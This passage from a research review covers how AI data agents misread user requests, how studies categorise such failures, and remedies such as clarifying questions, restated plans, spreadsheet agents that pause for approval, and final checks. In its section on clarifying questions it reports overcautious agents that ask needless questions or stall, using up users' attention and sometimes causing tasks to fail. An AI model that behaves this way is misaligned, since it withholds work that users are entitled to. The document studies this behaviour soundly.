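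Under Barke and colleagues' scheme, this is misalignment between intent and plan if the agent's plan never included the rating, and a failure to follow the plan if the plan included it but the agent left it out. The published account describes the tool calls but doesn't quote a plan, so the run could belong either to the category that made up 8% of their failures or to the one that made up 24%.

Under Zhang and colleagues' scheme, the run could count as task misinterpretation or as incorrect design of the analysis, because a missing filter also produces the wrong subset.

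The dropped condition also can't fully explain why this run failed. The scripts ignore extra titles, so an answer whose only error was including too many books would have passed. The agent must also have left out at least one of the 15 correct books or written its title in a form the script didn't recognise, and a single label for the run doesn't record this second error.

### Why the shares can't be compared

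The table shows the category closest to misreading in each of five studies. One of them, *Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026), tested how well 12 models plan tasks that require tools.

| Study | Closest category | Share | Of what |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zhang and colleagues | Task misinterpretation | 32% | KramaBench questions that lost credit |
| *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* | Incorrect plan | 31% or 42%, depending on the judge | Wrong answers |
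| Barke and colleagues | Misalignment between intent and plan | 8% | Failed runs |
| Tang and colleagues | Misread intent | 27% | Problems that users raised |
| Sun and colleagues | Misunderstood goal | 0.3% to 7.8%, depending on the model | All complete plans, including correct ones |

The categories differ most in how they treat stated conditions. Sun and colleagues count a violated constraint separately from a misunderstood goal and allow several labels per plan. In the same test, GPT-5 misunderstood the goal in 0.3% of its plans but violated a constraint in 16.4%, so its misreading rate depends heavily on whether violated constraints count. Tang and colleagues also separate the two, but the 51.5% of lost points in AvalancheBench covers several kinds of misjudged requirement.

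Most of the studies assign one main label per failure, but a run can go wrong several times. Barke and colleagues found 295 failures in 44 traces from one system. A rule that picks the earliest uncorrected error will tend to favour misreadings, since agents interpret a request before they compute anything, while one that picks the most visible error will tend to favour crashes and faulty code.

The choice of tasks also affects each failure type's share. The Data Agent Benchmark deliberately corrupts identifiers and hides values in free text to imitate messy company data. As a result, 84% of its questions require agents to extract values from text, which gives them many chances to make coding errors. Ambiguous questions were also reworded until the intended answer was clear, which leaves fewer chances for misreading. A company with clean tables and vaguely worded questions could see more misreading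 and fewer coding errors.

Errors by the judge can inflate a rare category. Suppose 10% of failures are misreadings, and a judge recognises 60% of those but also mislabels 10% of the other failures as misreadings. It will report that 15% of failures are misreadings (6% correctly labelled plus 9% mislabelled), so most of the cases it counts won't be misreadings.

Comparisons within a single study are safer. If the same judge applies the same labels to two versions of an agent on the same tasks, many of these distortions affect both alike. Researchers still need to read some of the traces themselves, because a change that makes an agent's plans easier to follow may also change how the judge labels its failures.

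## What reduces misreading

Users and developers can try to prevent a misreading before the agent starts, or catch it during the work or just before delivery. Few experiments measure misreadings directly. Most test how agents handle missing information or how people work with a new interface, so they support these remedies only indirectly.

### A clearer request

Users can write out a calculation instead of using a phrase that has a familiar default meaning. In the sales example, an agent is less likely to simply use a column headed "Revenue" if the user writes "gross revenue minus returns minus internal orders" instead of "net revenue". Naming the period, the regions and the sheet could also prevent errors of scope and output type. Developers can put lasting preferences in the system prompt, such as DUET's learned rule against giving advice. Writing these details takes a minute or two, but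 very long lists of conditions can be counterproductive because models meet a smaller share of them.

In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much agents depend on what the user writes down. They took 48 computer tasks, such as producing a report from access logs, and wrote seven versions of each. One version was complete, and in each of the others the goal, context or constraints were ambiguous or missing. Five models, each in four kinds of agent software, attempted every version three times, for a total of 20,160 runs.

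With complete instructions, agents obeyed the constraints in 98.7% of runs. When the instructions left out the constraints, agents obeyed them in 4.7% of runs but finished the work about as often (77.5%, compared with 77.0% with complete instructions). When the goal was missing, they finished in only 13.8% of runs. A user will probably notice unfinished work but may not notice that the agent broke an unstated constraint. Huang and colleagues therefore advise users to state first what the agent may do and which data it may use, then the result they want, then the inputs.

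These failures come from underspecified requests, not from misreadings. Most of the constraints also concern permitted tools, data and actions, so the 98.7% isn't evidence that agents would exclude internal orders as reliably.

### Checking a prompt before it runs

Software can look for gaps in a prompt before the agent acts on it. Feng, Zhao and Crisan (2026), in *IntentLint*, built a tool that does this for shared notebooks, which combine code, results and notes. In a preliminary study, five analysts had told them that unwritten assumptions slip into AI-generated code. The tool works in four steps:

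1. An analyst types a prompt. A language model infers the intention behind it from the prompt and the notebook, and proposes a rule that records it.
2. The analyst accepts, edits or rejects the rule. Each rule has an author, a description, a condition for when it applies, and a severity level (information, warning or error). Accepted rules are visible to the whole team.
3. In parallel, another model compares the prompt with the existing rules, which include ten defaults.
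4. If a rule applies, the tool explains the possible conflict and suggests a revised prompt. The analyst can revise the prompt or go ahead anyway.

For the prompt "add correlation analysis of all the variables", the tool warned that the data reference was ambiguous and suggested specific variables. In the sales example, a rule could record that this team's net revenue excludes returns and internal orders. If a colleague later asked for "revenue by region", the tool could ask which revenue they meant.

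Feng and colleagues had 16 people with data-analysis experience extend prepared notebooks on house prices and staff turnover, spending 20 minutes with IntentLint and 20 with the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. Participants edited their prompts 75 times with IntentLint and 40 times with Copilot, and edited code directly 18 times with IntentLint and 33 times with Copilot. On a seven-point scale, their median rating for spotting errors and conflicts early was 7 for IntentLint and 2 for Copilot.

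Participants saw an average of 22 messages per session, roughly one a minute, but their workload ratings didn't differ significantly between the tools. Some messages were false alarms, for example when two unrelated pieces of code used the same variable name. The tool's decisions about whether a rule applied to a prompt agreed fairly well with human judgements across 860 prompt-rule pairs (0.86 on average, compared with 0.92 between the two human coders).

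The study didn't test whether the analyses improved. Users can be expected to edit their prompts more when a tool suggests edits, but an agent can still drop a condition from an improved prompt. IntentLint checks the user's request, so it would not detect the error if the agent then left the internal orders in.

### A clarifying question

When a request is unclear, asking one good question can prevent a wrong answer. Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Ambig-DS* on 51 prediction tasks. They disguised the name of the column to predict, added a plausible second candidate, and removed the wording that distinguished them. Five agents predicted the wrong column in 39% to 63% of runs. When the agents could ask one question, which another model answered truthfully, this fell to 2% to 24%. GPT-5.4's average score was 0.61 on the original tasks, 0.32 on the unclear ones,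 and 0.52 on the unclear ones when it could ask a question.

Agents were much worse at knowing when to ask. The researchers tested two instructions on these tasks and on 61 others from which they had removed the measure used for scoring. The permissive instruction let agents ask one question. The cautious one told them to ask only if they couldn't solve the task from the prompt and data, and warned of a penalty for needless questions. The table shows the percentage of tasks on which each agent asked a question, first with the permissive instruction and then with the cautious one.

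| Model | Target unclear | Target stated | Scoring unclear | Scoring stated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98 / 94 | 51 / 0 | 100 / 70 | 33 / 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 98 / 96 | 88 / 2 | 95 / 16 | 95 / 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94 / 33 | 65 / 4 | 100 / 0 | 87 / 0 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 100 / 51 | 98 / 8 | 79 / 0 | 87 / 5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100 / 67 | 100 / 2 | 100 / 5 | 100 / 5 |

Questions about the "stated" tasks were needless, and many were about style or repeated what the prompt already contained. The cautious instruction almost eliminated these needless questions, but it also suppressed useful ones. With it, Gemini 3.1 Pro struck a fairly good balance, while the other four models rarely or never asked about the missing scoring measure. All five models now have successors.

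Training can improve how agents decide whether to ask for clarification. The agent in *CLEAT* (2026) asked about 85.6% of vague instructions and judged correctly whether to ask for 83.95% of all instructions, vague and clear. Its accuracy on clear instructions must therefore have been below 83.95%, so it asked needlessly about more than 16% of them.

A clarifying question also has to be specific. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) gives an example in which a user wants an amount from a table covering 2018 and 2019. One agent asked "Could you provide more context?", received only a rephrased request, and incorrectly answered 131,028. Another asked which period the user meant and gave the correct figure, 73,260. *ClarEval* (2026) lists generic questions as one of three common failures of coding agents, along with silently assuming an interpretation and inventing a constraint.

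*PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested agents that operate websites and applications for simulated users. Of the 609 questions the agents asked, only 24% were about a requirement the user had left out. Another 53% were about something the user had already stated, and 23% were unrelated to any requirement. Some of the 53% may have been reasonable, because some users had asked to review actions first. But asking a question can also cause an agent to fail. In one task, an agent asked which year was meant, and all four simulated users answered 2025 or 2026. The site had data for 2024, so all four runs failed. The agent had passed when it got the original request and asked nothing.

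Huang and colleagues estimated what the questions in their own tests would have been worth if users had answered them fully. The estimated gain in the success rate is

g = E[C × (F − J)]

where E is the average over runs, C is 1 if the agent asked and 0 if it didn't, J is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if it failed, and F is the same agent's success rate on the complete version of the task. The gain is large only if agents often ask in runs that would otherwise fail. It came to 24 percentage points when the goal was missing but only about three when the constraints were missing or ambiguous, because agents rarely asked about constraints. The estimate assumes that a reply restores everything the request left out, which real users may not manage.

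Clarifying questions mainly help with underspecified requests, because an agent that has already taken "net revenue" to mean the Revenue column has no reason to ask. Frequent questions also use up the user's attention, as with the over-cautious agent in IDA-Bench that ran out of rounds. Stating an assumption in the answer takes less of the user's attention, but agents seldom do this in a way that invites correction. In Ambig-DS, Gemini 3 Flash noted the ambiguity in 64% of its traces on the unclear targets, yet none of its answers told the user that they could change its choice. The highest rate at which any model told users this was 4%.

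### A restated plan

If the agent shows its plan before it starts, the user can correct a misreading that the agent hasn't detected. The plan has to be specific. "Calculate Q3 net revenue by region" only repeats the request, so it would look right however the agent interpreted "net". "Subtract returns from gross revenue for July to September" would show the user that the agent isn't going to subtract internal orders. A plan can also reveal a wrong output type, such as a written summary when the user wanted an edited sheet. However, the user has to wait for the plan and read it, and the agent may still depart from it.

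Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, began by watching eight people use a trial agent in Excel. The agent paused after each step and let the user correct that step. The task was to work out what a food warehouse needed to reorder. Participants liked the pauses but had five difficulties:

- They couldn't ask why the agent had made a choice.
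- They could see which cells had changed but not easily how the agent had calculated them.
- They hesitated to make corrections because they couldn't predict the effect on later steps.
- They found it hard to state their assumptions and constraints at the start.
- They didn't know what to question or what else to try.

In response, the researchers built PISTA, an Excel agent that shows its planned actions and an editable list of requirements before it starts. The list includes decisions the user may not have thought about, such as how to treat missing values. For the sales request, it could contain "exclude returns" and let the user add "exclude internal orders". The agent may misread the request when it infers these requirements, so the list helps only if the user compares it with what they want.

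### Checks during the work

PISTA pauses whenever it changes data or formulas, or makes a choice that affects later steps. At each pause it explains the step and shows the formula and the cells it reads and fills. The user can ask a question or correct that step alone. If later steps depend on the correction, PISTA creates a new version of them and keeps the old one for comparison. In the sales example, the user might see a formula that subtracts only returns and fix it before the figures reach the Summary sheet.

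In the main evaluation, 16 people used PISTA for one spreadsheet task and a version without these features for another. When using PISTA, they found more problems (2.12 per session against 1.75), wrote shorter prompts (an average of 13 words against 28), and explained what the agent had done in more detail. But they completed about the same share of the task requirements, 53% with PISTA and 50% with the other version.

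The problems participants found included some that the tool had pointed out, and the published counts don't separate misreadings from faulty formulas. The difference in problems found is also weak evidence because the study had only 16 participants. Participants reported feeling more in control and trusting the agent more, which could make them less careful. One said that with PISTA they "didn't feel the need to be as thorough" in checking. Step-by-step control seems most worthwhile when the workbook is important and the user knows what the formulas should do. For a quick question, pausing at each step may take longer than redoing a wrong answer.

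Some checks can run during the work without involving the user. The agent's software can return error messages to the model and let it try again. This helps when a script crashes, but it rarely helps when the agent has misread the request.

### Which failures each remedy repairs

Jin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?*, ran a large experiment on 1,872 tasks from nine benchmarks. They varied the model, the written instructions known as skills, the software around the model, and the limit on tokens and time. They compared results on the same tasks while changing one of these at a time, in nearly 900,000 runs. The software had four levels, each of which added something to the one before:

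| Level | What the software provides |
| --- | --- |
| Minimal | The benchmark's own prompt |
| Interface | A standard format for answers and tool calls |
| Error feedback | Error messages and up to three retries |
| Revision | One chance for the model to revise its work, without learning whether it was right |

In one comparison of fixes for failures by a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, the best remedy depended on the type of failure. The researchers classed 428 of the failures as problems of execution, interface or acting on the wrong item. Error feedback turned 33.5% of these into successes, compared with 18.4% for the next-best change that kept the same model. Where the model lacked a fact or declined to answer, switching to a stronger model succeeded in 65.5% of cases and the other changes in fewer than 2%. Where it had broken a procedure, adding a skill succeeded in 20.8% of cases and a simple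 rerun in 9.4%, but this result covers only 53 failures from one benchmark.

Jin and colleagues labelled 587 of 588 SpreadsheetBench failures as execution or tool failures. Error feedback raised Qwen3.5-9B's score on the benchmark from 9.3% to 24.9%, while all three kinds of skill lowered the average score across models. If the labels are right, clarifying questions and restated plans would have prevented almost none of those failures, and developers should address execution and tool failures first.

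However, the labels are poorly suited to finding misreadings, for four reasons:

- Logged errors determined 585 of the labels. A script that was meant to calculate gross revenue instead of net, and then crashed, would count as an execution failure.
- Another 171 failures have no label. A misreading that leaves no error message could easily be among them, and they make up 23% of the total.
- None of the eight categories is for a misread request. The nearest cover broken task rules, faulty reasoning and acting on the wrong cell or document.
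- When one of the researchers checked 20 of the spreadsheet labels, only seven held up.

Fixing the logged error often didn't make the workbook correct either. With error feedback, Qwen3.5-9B fixed about two thirds of the spreadsheet errors it responded to, but only about a fifth of those runs ended with a correct workbook. The remaining faults could have been misreadings or wrong formulas, so although the result is good evidence that crashes are common in these tasks, it is only weak evidence that misreadings are rare. DataSpace, which looked for misunderstood questions, found far more of them than computation errors.

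### A final check against the request

A final check compares the finished work with each thing the user asked for, as the AvalancheBench researchers recommend. For the four-region request, the checklist could look like this:

| Check | Correct result | Misreading it catches |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reopen the saved workbook and read the Summary sheet. | One figure each for North, South, East and West | Missing regions, only a total, a trend instead of figures, or advice instead of an edit |
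| Find the earliest and latest dates among the orders counted. | Both in Q3 of the right year | Revenue for the whole year |
| Recalculate each figure from the original rows as gross revenue minus returns and internal orders. | 350, 300, 210 and 170 | Gross revenue, or a dropped exclusion |
| List the types of order still included, and read the filter in the code. | No returns or internal orders, and a filter for each | A dropped exclusion that happens not to change the figures |
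| Compare all the other sheets with a copy of the original file. | No changes | Edits to sheets that the user wanted left alone |

Suppose the agent included internal orders and wrote 400, 300, 250 and 185. The answer passes the first two checks and the last, but fails the recalculation in North, East and West. The figure for South is right, so only the missing filter in the code reveals the error there.

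The checklist has to come from the user's words. If the agent writes it from a plan that omits internal orders, the checklist will omit them too. Code can run most of these checks in seconds, but writing them may take as long as the original calculation. They are worth writing for a report that someone repeats every quarter, but probably not for a single quick figure.

### Why the same model may repeat the misreading

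The simplest final check is to ask the agent whether its answer meets the request, but this can miss a misreading. If the model first took "net revenue" to mean revenue minus returns, it may well do so again, because the wording and the model's tendencies haven't changed. Its context also contains its own plan and a tidy table, which make that reading look settled.

Suppose an agent and a checker would each misread ten of the same 100 requests. If their mistakes are independent, the checker will misread about one of the agent's ten and may catch the other nine. If the same phrases mislead both, it could approve all ten. Some agents in the AgentFuel tests gave the same wrong answer three times in a row, so their errors were not independent.

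Jin and colleagues found that adding a revision rarely raised scores by much. Across six benchmarks, it roughly doubled the number of tokens but raised the score by five points or more in only seven of 96 comparisons. On SpreadsheetBench, which was not one of the six, revision raised Qwen3.5-9B's score from 24.9% to 30.4%. The researchers don't report whether the extra successes came from corrected misreadings or from repaired code.

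One of their cases closely resembles returning the wrong kind of output. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 62.0% of a set of questions correctly on its own. When given a skill developed for Qwen3.5-9B, it put a worksheet of extracted facts where the answer belonged, and its score fell to 13.6%. It could still find the right answer, which appeared somewhere in 74.1% of its responses. After error feedback and a revision, its score was still only 12.2%. The worksheet caused no error message, and the model didn't identify it as the wrong output.

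A developer can make the check more independent by giving a fresh session only the request and having it write the checklist before it sees the plan or the answer. Using a different model may also help, although it could misread requests in the same ways if it was trained on similar data. A persuasive explanation is less likely to affect a check written in code, but the check will repeat any misreading by whoever wrote it. Jin and colleagues didn't compare these arrangements, so it is unknown how much they help with data requests. For an important figure, the user should at least read the checklist, because they know best whether "net" was supposed to exclude internal orders.
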